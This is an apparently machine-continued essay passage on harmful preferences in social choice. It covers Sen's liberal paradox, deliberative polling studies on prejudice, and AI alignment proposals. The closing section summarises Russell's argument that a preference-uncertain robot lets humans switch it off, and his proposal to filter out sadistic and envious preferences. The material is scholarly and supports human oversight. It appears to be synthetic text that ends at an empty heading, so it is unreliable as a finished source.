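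Rawls's view resolves a case that Harsanyi's does not, in which a homeowner bears a family no ill will but wants nobody of its religion on his street. Rawls would exclude this preference whatever the homeowner's motive, because it conflicts with the family's equal freedom to live where it chooses.

Rawls's theory also distinguishes taxation from torture in Sen's example, even though each person's utility is the same in both cases. His principles may permit or even require a tax that redistributes income to the poorer person. Torture violates a basic liberty, and Rawls ranked liberty above economic gains, so no improvement in anybody's income could justify it.

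The office worker is a less clear case. He violates no principle of justice by hoping that his colleague will miss a promotion, or by enjoying the news if she loses it to someone better qualified. Rawls's principles only rule out the claim that his hope gives anyone a reason to hold her back.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Rights can also conflict with preferences that everybody shares. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with very modest rights. He argued that society should let you have pink walls or sleep on your belly, even if most people would prefer that you didn't.

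His best-known example concerns two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sexual content. One man is a prude, and Sen calls the other lewd. Either of them may read the book, or neither. They rank the three outcomes as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd reader | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |

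As in Chang's version of the story, each man cares more about whether the other reads the book than about whether he reads it himself. Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads it.

1. If the choice is between the lewd reader reading it and nobody reading it, only the lewd reader's own reading is at stake. He wants to read it, so society should rank his reading it above nobody reading it.
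2. If the choice is between the prude reading it and nobody reading it, only the prude's own reading is at stake. He doesn't want to, so society should rank nobody reading it above the prude reading it.
3. Both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd reader reading it. Under the weak Pareto principle, society should rank the prude reading it above the lewd reader reading it.

Society's ranking is now circular. It places the lewd reader reading it above nobody reading it, nobody reading it above the prude reading it, and the prude reading it above the lewd reader reading it. Whichever outcome society chooses, it ranks another one higher.

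Sen proved that no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a social ranking without such circles, obey the weak Pareto principle, and give each of at least two people the final say over even one pair of alternatives. The conflict doesn't depend on there being only one copy of a book. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Bob, each want pink walls on their own house but care even more that the other's walls are white. If both exercise their rights, both houses will have pink walls, although both neighbours would prefer two white houses.

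### How meddling produces the circle

The problem comes entirely from the two readers' preferences about what the other reads. Suppose, for illustration, that the prude loses 2 units of utility by reading the book and 3 if the lewd reader reads it. The lewd reader gains 2 by reading it and 3 if the prude does.

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 |
| The prude reads it | −2 | 3 |
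| The lewd reader reads it | −3 | 2 |

These figures produce the rankings in Sen's example. If the prude's distress at the lewd reader's enjoyment falls from 3 units to 1, he still disapproves, but he would rather let the lewd reader have the book than read it himself. The two men then no longer agree on anything that conflicts with their rights, and society can rank the lewd reader reading it first, nobody reading it second and the prude reading it last. The same happens if the lewd reader's delight at the prude's discomfort falls from 3 units to 1, because he would then rather read the book himself.

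In this example, the circle requires two people who each care more about the other's reading than about their own. Several theorists discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoid the paradox by assuming that people are tolerant, or at least not meddlesome. Their assumption explains why many societies can respect both rights and unanimous preferences most of the time, but it doesn't help a society decide what to do about people like these two.

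Sen thought that society should sometimes reject a unanimous preference if it depends on illiberal wants. Nozick would always put rights first. Kaplow and Shavell also proved that the Pareto principle can conflict with other values, but they would keep the principle and give rights no independent weight.

### Trading rights away

Gibbard suggested in 1974 that the two men could keep their rights and still get what they both prefer if they were free to make a deal. The prude promises to read the book, and the lewd reader promises to leave it alone. Each gives up something his right would have secured in exchange for something he wants more. Gibbard thought it would be paternalistic to stop them. Chang agrees, and his own procedure for putting unanimity first includes rights that their holders may waive. The political theorist Brian Barry held that liberalism protects a person's private sphere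 from unwanted interference but does not stop him from trading away control over it.

Sen objected that Gibbard always sacrifices what people want for their own lives to what they want for other people's. Chang replies that each man makes this sacrifice himself, because of his own priorities. The prude cares more about what the lewd reader reads than about his own reading.

Sen also observed that the deal would be hard to enforce, since the lewd reader cannot easily make sure that the prude reads the book. Chang regards this as a practical obstacle that doesn't show the deal would be undesirable if the men could carry it out.

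Sen's deeper objection was that the men might not want the deal. The lewd reader might long for the prude to read the book and still think a decent person reads what he likes and lets others do the same. Sen argued that both men could then be happier if the prude read the book, although they would refuse to arrange it. Chang answers that they would no longer share a preference, all things considered, so refusing the deal would not violate the Pareto principle. Sen can call it a violation only if he measures utility by happiness instead of by what people would choose. Chang finds a Pareto principle based on happiness much less compelling, because under it people would be at fault for turning down a benefit they do not want.

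By 1992 Sen agreed that people should generally be free to exchange such rights. The remaining disagreement is about whether liberals should want to exchange them.

Trading has worse effects when the harmful preference is a prejudice. Suppose 150 neighbours would each pay £1,000 to have a family of another religion leave their street, and the family would accept £100,000 to go. If the neighbours offer £120,000, everyone involved prefers the deal. The family's right to stay ensures that it doesn't leave at a loss, but it still leaves because its neighbours are hostile to its religion.

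The neighbours might go further and all promise never to sell a house to anybody of that religion. Such agreements were once common in American cities, where white owners used them to exclude black buyers. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), which Chang cites, the Supreme Court held that states could not enforce them. A defender of waivable rights can reject the agreement because the excluded buyers never consented to it, even if all the owners preferred it. But the family that takes the money did consent, so anyone who also objects to that deal must think that something matters besides the consent of the people involved.

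### Ignoring meddlesome wants, or changing what a right is

A society could instead ignore the two men's wants about each other when it decides whether they agree. The prude would then count as indifferent to what the lewd reader reads, and the lewd reader to what the prude reads, so they would no longer agree that the prude should read the book. Chang accepts that this removes the conflict, but he thinks it shows too little respect for what the men want. Both want the deal and, at least in Sen's example, it hurts nobody else. He would ignore such wants only where satisfying them requires a sacrifice from someone else, such as the victim of an expulsion.

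Other critics think Sen misdescribed rights. In his theorem, a right is the power to decide how society ranks two states of affairs. The economists Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura rejected this in 1992, and many theorists now treat a right as a freedom to act. On this view, the lewd reader is free to pick up the book and the prude is free to refuse it. Their choices produce an outcome, and nobody has to claim that society ranks it above the others.

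This removes the contradiction from the theory. But if each man does as he pleases, the lewd reader will read the book, although both men would prefer that the prude read it. They still have to decide whether to make a deal for the prude to read it instead.

### A weaker principle of non-interference

The economists Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani proposed a less demanding principle than Sen's. It only prevents society from changing its ranking to the disadvantage of a person who has suffered a loss, without giving anyone the power to settle part of that ranking. Suppose society ranks A above B. One person then becomes worse off in both, but is still better off in A than in B, and nobody else's welfare changes. The principle requires society to keep ranking A above B.

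Adding up welfare can violate this. Suppose Ann has 10 units of welfare in A and 4 in B, while Bob has 5 in A and 10 in B. The total is 15 in A and 14 in B, so a utilitarian chooses A. Then Ann falls ill, and her welfare drops to 4 in A and 3 in B. The total is now 9 in A and 13 in B, so because Ann fell ill, the utilitarian switches to B, which is worse for her than A.

In *Non-interference implies equality* (2009), Mariotti and Veneziani combined this principle with two others: that society should treat everyone alike, and that it should prefer an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody. They proved that the only way to satisfy all three is to choose the outcome that is best for the worst-off person, comparing the next worst-off only to break a tie. A libertarian-sounding principle of leaving people alone thus leads to a strongly egalitarian rule. They later extended the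 principle to cover gains as well as losses, and found that only a dictatorial rule could satisfy both the extended principle and the weak Pareto principle.

However, Mariotti and Veneziani's principle is a poor defence against hostile neighbours, because it applies only if nobody else's welfare changes. If Bob dislikes Ann and enjoys her illness, his welfare rises, so the principle no longer protects her. The rule it leads to is no safer, since it can favour expelling someone if that makes a miserable neighbour happier. To protect victims of malice, the principle would need a measure of welfare that already excludes malicious satisfactions.

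### Norms for machines in place of preferences

These arguments entered AI research through the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system reliably act in accordance with human values. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, wrote an influential account of the problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He compared several things an AI system might follow, including people's instructions, preferences and interests, and observed that some preferences are harmful. He argued that because people disagree about morality, designers should look for principles that people with different views could accept as fair. He took much of this approach from Rawls.

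Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a broader critique in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call a set of assumptions behind much alignment research "preferentist". These include the assumptions that human behaviour more or less maximises the satisfaction of preferences and that a rational agent maximises expected utility. It supposedly follows that a machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a machine serving many people should satisfy the sum of their preferences.

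Some critics of preference-based approaches argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking of options leaves out. They add that neither expected utility theory nor Harsanyi's theorem specifies which preferences are acceptable. A sum of the preferences people report may therefore reflect neither their welfare nor what anyone could justify. Computing the best outcome for everybody is also intractable, and people may have an incentive to misreport what they want.

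Instead of summing people's preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should follow the norms of a good assistant. They want the people a system affects to negotiate and agree on its norms, and they expect these norms to differ between systems. They do not want a single powerful machine that acts on humanity's combined preferences.

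Suppose, for example, that a machine lends out library books. If it maximised the sum of everybody's preferences, it would have to weigh a lewd reader's pleasure in a book against the distress of prudes, and might refuse the loan if the town had enough of them. If it followed the norms of a good librarian, it would lend the book to a reader who asked for it, because a prude's feelings about what other people read are not a librarian's concern.

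But roles don't always protect people. A machine that screens tenants for landlords also has a role, and landlords who dislike a minority could write its norms to disfavor that minority. Under the proposal, tenants would have a say in those norms too, and it is this say that protects the minority, rather than the idea of a role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a wide-ranging review and a research agenda, not as a decisive argument. Much depends on how the negotiations would go.

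### Who decides which rights and norms hold

A defender of preferences can ask who should decide which rights or norms hold, if not people acting on their preferences. This is a serious question because people have appealed to rights to support bad causes, as American slaveholders did when they defended slavery as a property right. An official who claims to know people's rights may be just as biased as one who claims to know their true preferences.

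People can decide a question even when their wants don't determine the right answer. Jurors decide whether a defendant is guilty, but a juror who votes to convict because she wants him in prison has misused her vote. Similarly, citizens voting on a bill of rights can vote on what people owe one another rather than on what they would enjoy. This shows that the position is coherent, but it doesn't protect a minority from voters who sincerely believe that its members have no rights.

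Defenders of preferences must also decide whose preferences to include and how much weight to give each person before they can add the preferences up. A country, for example, cannot hold a vote of all its members to decide who its members are, because it would first need to know who may vote.

Hausman offers a modest alternative that relies only on platitudes, which are claims about well-being that nearly everybody accepts. Hersch suggests that one could identify these by asking enough people. But in a town where nearly everyone believes that a despised minority is happier among its own kind, that belief would count as a platitude. The evidential view gives less weight to people's spite than a simple sum of preferences does, but it can still go wrong when people share a mistaken belief.

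Rawls relied on an imaginary agreement among people who do not know who they will be. Their ignorance prevents them from favouring themselves, but this alone does not protect a victim. The 102 people about to draw lots are equally ignorant, and all of them favour expelling the loser. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic terms of their society would not gamble in this way. They would refuse because the person in the worst position loses 100 units.

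Many critics, including Harsanyi, found this attitude to risk too cautious. But Rawls has another reason to expect a refusal, which is that his choosers care about primary goods, and these don't include satisfied hatred. If they count only primary goods, expulsion takes a great deal from the victim and gives the other 101 people nothing, so even a chooser willing to gamble would vote against it. The protection then comes from Rawls's decision about what the choosers should care about. He defended that decision by arguing that it fits our considered judgements about justice, so someone who doesn't share those judgements need not accept the result.

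Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an agreement among the people affected, which gives victims a say. The result depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose a family and its 150 hostile neighbours have to agree on norms for a machine that allocates housing. If everyone may live where they like until there is an agreement, the family can refuse any norm that would exclude it. But if the neighbours' association controls who moves in until then, the neighbours can refuse any norm that requires them to tolerate the family. The family therefore needs a right to live on the street before the negotiation begins, so that right cannot come from the negotiation.

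## Whether deliberation changes or removes harmful preferences

In a negotiation over norms, each side bargains for as much of what it already wants as it can get, so the neighbours' hostility stays as it was. Theorists of deliberative democracy think that people who give one another reasons for and against a decision may stop wanting some of the things they wanted at the start. If discussion could end the neighbours' hostility, a council would not need to filter it out.

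### Preferences as material for discussion

Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, argued that adding up preferences treats citizens like shoppers. A shopper's choice of bread mainly affects herself, so nobody else has grounds to question her taste, but a voter also chooses for other people, who may object if spite or sadism shapes the result. Elster thought politics should create justice as well as prevent waste, and that adding up the preferences people already have is a poor way to create justice.

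The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offered the best-known alternative to combining or filtering preferences. As Elster presents his view, a political system should try to change preferences through public debate. Habermas described an ideal discussion in which people raise and answer every argument and nobody coerces anybody. Its participants would come to agree about the common good, leaving no conflicting preferences to add up.

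The American philosopher Joshua Cohen argued that a decision is legitimate if free and equal people could agree to it after reasoning together. In such a discussion, merely having a preference doesn't count as a reason. A homeowner who wants no family of a certain religion on his street has to offer that family a reason it could accept, and "I don't want you here" isn't one. Cohen's test applies to the reasons for a decision, so a decision to let the family stay can be legitimate even if the homeowner still wants them to leave.

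A defender of aggregation might reply that the only alternative to taking people's wants as given is censorship or paternalism, which officials would abuse. Elster observed that Goodin answers this objection by defending a kind of self-censorship. Habermas answers that people can also change their own minds, in which case nobody has overruled them.

### How talking might change a want

Deliberation can change a preference that depends on a false belief by giving the person new facts. A planner can also correct for false beliefs by estimating what people would want if they were informed, but in a discussion people can question the evidence themselves and don't have to trust an official's guess. New facts do little to change the preferences of a sadist or of a smoker who already knows the risks.

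Meeting the people affected may change the preferences of someone who knows the facts but has never thought much about them. A commuter who has read about air pollution for years may change his mind only when the mother of a sick child describes a night in hospital. Contact could also weaken a homeowner's prejudice against people they have never spoken to. It is less likely to change the mind of an office worker who hopes a colleague will miss a promotion, since he already sees her every day.

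Malicious and meddlesome wants are more vulnerable to a demand for reasons that others could accept. The office worker can hardly tell a promotion panel that he would enjoy his colleague's disappointment. If he looks for a better reason and finds none, he may become less sure of what he wants. But he may also find one. Elster pointed out that groups often sincerely adopt whatever theory of society makes their own advantage look like the only route to the common good. A homeowner looking for a respectable argument could persuade himself that the newcomers will lower standards at the local school, which would make him harder to dissuade than before.

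Some people only want to appear fair. A homeowner like this might talk about parking at the meeting, then vote in the secret ballot to keep the family out. The discussion has changed what he says but not what he wants. Polite debate is therefore weak evidence that anyone's hostility has gone. Goodin accepted much the same limit on his proposed rule for debates in Congress.

Elster considered the more hopeful idea, which he traced to the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, that someone who keeps praising the common good without meaning it may eventually come to care about it. He called this a psychological claim that could turn out to be false. He also worried that people might adjust their wants only because it is uncomfortable to say one thing and mean another. They would then have adapted to their own words, as the fox adapted to the grapes he couldn't reach, without being persuaded by any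 argument.

### What deliberative polls have found

To see whether a preference has changed, a researcher has to ask about it privately. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed deliberative polling, which does this. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite its members to a weekend of discussion. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts who disagree. They don't have to reach agreement, and at the end they answer the original survey questions again, anonymously.

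In 2019, an experiment called America in One Room used this method with a national sample. *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, by Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues, reports that 523 registered voters from 47 states took part, with a control group of 844. The participants discussed immigration, healthcare, the economy and taxes, the environment and foreign policy. The control group answered the same questions without attending, which helps to separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of the news. According to Stanford News (2021), Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of 49 proposals. By the end they had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and the change was statistically significant on 19 of those.

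One of the largest changes was in the share of Republican participants who favoured forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries, which fell from 79% to 40% (Colorado Politics, 2026). Many of these Republicans had worried that such immigrants paid no taxes and might be a source of crime. In *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, Fishkin attributes the change to evidence from the discussions that these immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. His explanation fits a preference that depended on mistaken beliefs. It is harder to tell why the remaining 40% still favoured forced return. Some may have disliked immigrants, while others may have thought, without wishing anyone harm, that a government should enforce its laws.

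*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) also reports a large fall in affective polarisation, or dislike of people for supporting the other party. This is more relevant to malicious preferences than any change in policy views, because it concerns how people feel about one another.

The effects may not all last. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, participants went back to their old views but were more likely in the long run to engage in civil society. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites a follow-up, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that deliberation persistently reduces affective polarisation. These claims could both be true, because a person can return to an old opinion about taxes and still dislike opponents less than before.

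### The Bulgarian poll on the Roma

A deliberative poll in Bulgaria provides a more direct test, because many participants disliked the Roma, whose future they were discussing. The Roma are an ethnic minority, and many live in extreme poverty in segregated neighbourhoods. Over a weekend in April 2007, 255 people, about 25 of them Roma, discussed housing, crime and education in 17 small groups. The figures below cover all participants and combine strong and mild agreement. They come from the organisers' summary, *Deliberative Poll® Supports Integration of the Roma in Bulgarian Society*, and from Siu, Fishkin and Giles (2014), in *Deliberating in Deep Divisions*.

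| Participants who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| thought the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods | 43% | 21% |
| wanted the government to hire more Roma police officers | 32% | 56% |
| wanted to close Roma schools and take the children by bus to new ones | 42% | 66% |
| thought Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease that affect everyone | 60% | 69% |
| thought the Roma commit crimes because it is in their nature | 45% | 41% |
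| felt unfavourably towards the Roma | 35% | 23% |

Support for segregation fell by half, but participants didn't come to think much better of the Roma. Many of those who stopped disliking them became only neutral. The average feeling toward the Roma rose from 5.5 to 5.7 on a scale of 0 to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The small change in the belief that crime is in the Roma's nature could also be due to chance.

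After the discussion, more participants also thought that Roma neighbourhoods were a danger to everyone else, and some of them may have favoured mixed neighbourhoods for that reason. A Roma family looking for a flat benefits from such a person's vote whatever the motive, but might lose that support if the person decided that mixing was more dangerous. The poll is therefore better evidence that discussion can change what people want done about a minority than that it can remove their prejudice. The published results also compare the same people's answers before and after, without a control group, so part of the change may have other causes.

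### What meeting the minority adds

A weekend of this kind combines facts, contact and argument, so it is hard to tell which of them changed people's minds. In *Intergroup Contact in Deliberative Contexts*, Kim, Fishkin and Luskin (2018) separated out the effect of contact by comparing discussion groups within each of two polls, the Bulgarian one and a 2001 poll on reconciliation with Aboriginal Australians. In Australia, the organisers had randomly assigned about half of the 339 non-Aboriginal participants to groups with Aboriginal members. The others went through the same weekend in groups without any.

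Participants who met Aboriginal people in their groups ended up more willing to support a formal acknowledgement of past wrongs. The difference was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on a five-point question. Contact made no clear difference to support for government assistance or for teaching Aboriginal history, perhaps because support for both was already high. In Bulgaria, 189 of the 230 non-Roma participants happened to be in groups with Roma members, and contact raised their support for help with housing by 0.10. Weak evidence suggested that this effect was strongest among people whose earlier dealings with the Roma had been bad. That would be encouraging, since a council most needs to persuade such people.

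Kim and colleagues also asked why contact mattered. In the Australian data, people who had met Aboriginal participants were more aware of how disadvantaged Aboriginal people are, and this awareness accounted for at least part of the change in their views, while factual knowledge did not. But the researchers measured knowledge with three quiz questions about Aboriginal history, and measured awareness of disadvantage with questions about such things as health, life expectancy and imprisonment, which are also matters of fact. Perhaps people learned the facts that changed their views from the Aboriginal participants they met.

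Research on intergroup contact in other settings gives reason for caution. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, reports that small experiments find stronger effects than large ones, as we would expect if researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished. The largest and most naturalistic experiments often find limited effects on prejudice. *What Happens When Minipublics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?*, a study of organised citizen discussions in Northern Ireland, concludes that the prospects for changing attitudes are more limited there.

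### When discussion makes people more extreme

Deliberation can also strengthen a harmful preference. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people from two Colorado cities discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Residents of Boulder, which is mostly liberal, met separately from residents of Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group became more alike, and the gap between the cities grew.

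*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports on group discussions of three issues. Civil unions are the most relevant here, because an objection to them may be a preference about how other people live. When people who already shared that objection discussed it together, they came to hold it more strongly. Even people's anonymous opinions became more extreme and more uniform, so they were not merely saying what the group wanted to hear.

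This effect, known as group polarisation, doesn't require anybody to lie or argue badly. Suppose six neighbours each have a different complaint about a family. After they meet, each knows of six reasons to want the family gone, and knows that five other people feel the same way. If nobody says anything in the family's favour, the discussion will probably make all of them more hostile. In *Going to Extremes*, Sunstein (2009) argues that groups often do things their members would never do alone, and his examples include neighbourhood groups, police officers and people who commit genocide.

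Deliberative polls don't seem to push groups towards extremes. Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 of these polls in *Deliberative Distortions?*, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, giving 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. The group's average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme in about 45% of these cases, and slightly more often it moved the other way. The typical shift was only 0.022 towards the middle on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual participants did change their answers, by about 0.2 on average.

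Luskin and colleagues take this as a sign that people were weighing arguments instead of seeking one another's approval. Their results count against the idea that discussion always drives people to extremes. But a group can remain hostile without polarising. One that began at 0.9 on a scale of hostility and moved by the average amount would still be at about 0.88. Fishkin is an author of several of the most favourable studies, including this one, so independent tests would be especially valuable.

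### Unequal influence

Habermas and Cohen both imagined a discussion among equals, but real discussions often fall short of that because some groups are more likely to take part. Elster expected privileged people to be overrepresented among those who take the trouble to participate. Enríquez and colleagues similarly complain that town halls and public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. Even in the Bulgarian poll, which began with a random sample, 24% of those who attended had a university degree, compared with 17% of those who didn't attend.

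Those who do attend may not get an equal hearing. In a laboratory experiment published in 2012, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found that women had substantially less voice and authority than men in some discussion groups. The gap disappeared in groups with many women that decided by majority. It also disappeared in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously, apparently because people pay more attention to an outnumbered member when they need her agreement.

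Luskin and colleagues looked for unequal influence in deliberative polls by checking whether groups moved towards the initial opinions of their male, richer or better-educated members. For each kind of advantage, groups did so slightly less than half the time. This is reassuring about where opinions ended up, but the measure doesn't record who spoke, who interrupted or whose arguments others ignored. It also doesn't cover ethnicity, which matters most when a majority discusses how to treat a minority.

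In Bulgaria, the Roma participants became harsher towards their own group. Over the weekend, the share who strongly disagreed with building walls around Roma ghettos fell from 92% to 55%, and the share who rejected the claim that the Roma commit crimes because it is in their nature fell from 75% to 43%. These figures are rough, because there were only about 25 Roma participants and each accounts for four percentage points. Their ratings of every ethnic group fell, including Germans and Russians, so they may also have begun to use the scales differently. Siu and colleagues say they don't know the reason.

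The Roma participants may have learned something about their own communities, as the organisers would hope, or they may have given in to the majority's opinion. Elster warned about this kind of conformity and thought a little discussion could be worse than none if it led only some people to put the common good first. If members of a minority leave a discussion more willing to accept a wall, while the majority keeps its prejudice, the minority's changed preferences will make an unjust policy look more acceptable.

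### Which features seem to matter

The Colorado groups were like-minded, whereas a deliberative poll mixes people at random. This is probably the most important difference, because people in a mixed group are more likely to hear arguments against what they want. Balanced briefing materials can also supply arguments that nobody in the room would have thought of, and moderators can draw out quiet people and restrain talkative ones.

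Luskin and colleagues also point out that groups in a deliberative poll don't have to reach a decision, so nobody has to give way for the sake of agreement. The organisers discourage shows of hands and early statements of policy preferences, because these reveal where the majority stands. Participants are supposed to say what a policy would lead to, and whether that would be good or bad, before saying whether they support it.

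Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence about what each feature contributes. A deliberative poll includes all of them, so a good result doesn't show which ones were necessary. Kim and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence about mixed groups, because in Australia the organisers randomly assigned people to groups with or without minority members.

Random mixing doesn't guarantee that the people whom others dislike will be present. If 5% of a population belongs to a minority and organisers randomly put 15 people into each group, a given group has a 46% chance of containing nobody from the minority (0.95^15). A random sample from a large town will almost certainly leave out a single family. Organisers who want the neighbours to hear from the family would have to invite it, and the family might reasonably dread spending a weekend defending its right to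 stay.

### Voting after the discussion

Elster thought that discussion could supplement aggregation but never replace it, because people run out of time, often soonest when the issue matters most, and unanimity is rare. He would have trusted a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it, since people may agree only because they see which way the majority is going. Cohen also accepted that even an ideal discussion may end without agreement and that a majority vote must then settle the matter. Grossi (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that, among online platforms, LiquidFeedback supports a vote after the discussion, while Polis only collects people's views and leaves the decision to someone else.

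Discussion may at least make the vote more coherent. Suppose a town can leave a hostel for refugees open, impose a curfew on it or close it, and three voters rank the options like this:

- Ann: open, curfew, closed
- Bob: curfew, closed, open
- Carl: closed, open, curfew

Majority voting on these rankings produces a cycle, as it did with the three ideal advisers. This can't happen if the voters' rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from his favourite, in either direction. Suppose that after a discussion all three see the issue as how much freedom to give the refugees. Carl still wants the hostel closed, but he now prefers a curfew to leaving it open. The curfew then beats each alternative two votes to one.

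Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) tested this idea with data from deliberative polls. They found that people's rankings came closer to fitting a single line after deliberation. The change was greater on issues that had received less public attention, and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement about which option was best didn't fully explain the change.

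This reduces the risk of a cycle without removing any hostility. In the example, Carl still wants to be rid of the refugees as much as before. If Bob adopted Carl's new ranking, all three voters would fit the line, there would be no cycle, and the majority would close the hostel.

Hostile preferences that remain after discussion still count in the vote. Suppose 800 of a town's 1,000 voters want to expel a family. If discussion changes the minds of 350 of them, only 450 still want the family to go, and it can stay. If it changes the minds of only 250, the other 550 are a majority, and their votes count in full even though they have heard the arguments against expulsion. The family therefore still needs a right against expulsion, or a filter that excludes hostile preferences, in case discussion persuades too few people.

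Most voters will not have taken part in the deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues note that deliberative polls rarely involve more than a few hundred people and that citizens' assemblies typically have between 50 and 200 members. They argue that AI could help many more people take part. Without wider participation, even a perfect discussion would have little direct effect on a national vote. In a country with five million voters, a deliberative poll that changed the minds of all 500 participants would change one vote in 10,000.

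## A machine that learns people's preferences and acts on them

A deliberative poll takes a weekend and reaches a few hundred people. A machine that inferred people's preferences from their behavior could cover millions without a meeting. Some computer scientists think AI systems in general should work this way, and companies already train chatbots on a simpler version. In both cases, the machine learns harmful preferences along with the rest, and its designers have to decide what it should do about them.

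### Russell's uncertain machine

The best-known proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He thinks his field made a mistake when it defined an intelligent machine as one that achieves whatever objective its designers give it. Designers can rarely write down everything people care about, and a capable machine may pursue an incomplete objective at the expense of the things they left out. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, bases a different kind of machine on three principles:

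- Its only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
- It learns about them, ultimately, from how people behave.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses "behaviour" broadly to include choices, requests, commands, failures to act, and even the objects and institutions that people have made.

*Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), a set of slides from a talk, gives an example of how the learning works. A woman values staples at 51 cents each and paperclips at 49. Her robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. She first chooses two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. If she considered only her own choice, she would take two staples, worth $1.02. But the robot would infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, bringing the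 total to $46.92. If she takes one of each, worth $1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, bringing the total to $51.00. She does better by giving up two cents to show the robot that she hardly minds which she gets.

People therefore behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. The woman does this to inform the robot, but a homeowner who knew that a machine ignored religious hostility could deceive it by complaining about parking instead.

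Uncertainty about people's preferences also gives the machine a reason to let them stop it. For example, a robot might consider an action that has a 60% chance of benefiting its owner by 10 units and a 40% chance of harming him by 20. Acting is worth −2 units on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Proposing the action and letting the owner switch the robot off if he objects is worth 6, because he blocks the action only when it would hurt him. Russell reports a proof that a robot uncertain about human preferences never gains by preventing people from switching it off.

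This protects the person who controls the switch. If the owner is a sadist and the action would hurt his neighbour, he will tell the robot to go ahead, so the neighbour is safe only if the robot also serves her.

### Sadism, envy and pride

Russell wants the machine to serve everyone its actions affect, and he starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum. In his slides, under the heading "Nasty", he also tells the designer to "zero out negative-altruism preferences", such as sadism, pride and envy.

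His book *Human Compatible* (2019) explains why he groups these three together. Let w_A and w_B be the well-being of Alice and Bob, apart from their feelings about each other. Alice cares about Bob's well-being to degree C, envies him to degree E when he is better off, and takes pride to degree P in being ahead of him. Her utility is then

w_A + C·w_B − E·(w_B − w_A) + P·(w_A − w_B)

which equals

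(1 + E + P)·w_A + (C − E − P)·w_B

If Alice's envy and pride together exceed her kindness, the number multiplying Bob's well-being is negative, so she gains when Bob loses, just as a sadist would.

Zeroing out such a preference is harder than it sounds. Suppose C is 0.2, E is 0.3 and P is 0.1, so that Alice's utility is 1.4·w_A − 0.2·w_B. If a machine replaced the −0.2 with zero, it would be left with 1.4·w_A, and Alice's envy and pride would give her own well-being 40% more weight than that of somebody who never compares herself with others. A better filter would set E and P to zero, leaving w_A + 0.2·w_B. But to do this the machine has to know how much of the −0.2 comes from each feeling, and it can't learn that from Alice's choices, because a mild sadist who feels no envy or pride, and whose C is −1/7, would make exactly the same ones.

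The filter also keeps kindness, so in Bierbrauer's example of the cake it would still penalise Harry for his generosity.

The slides are brief, and Russell's later essay is less definite. It lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the open research problems, along with people's desire to rank above others.

One result on the slides could weaken some prejudices without any filter. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree about how likely events are. Russell cites work in which he, Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai drop this assumption and find that the weights on people's preferences should then shift towards those whose predictions come true. For example, a homeowner thinks there is an 80% chance that burglaries will rise if a certain family moves in, while his neighbour thinks the chance is 20%. If they start with equal weights and burglaries don't rise, his weight falls to 20%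 of the total and hers rises to 80%. Each of them would have accepted this rule in advance, since each expected to be right.

This method reduces the influence of a prejudice that depends on false predictions, without anyone having to judge the prejudice wicked. But it also gives less weight to the homeowner's other preferences, including his wish for medical care, and it does not reduce the influence of a sadist whose beliefs are accurate.

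### Coherent extrapolated volition

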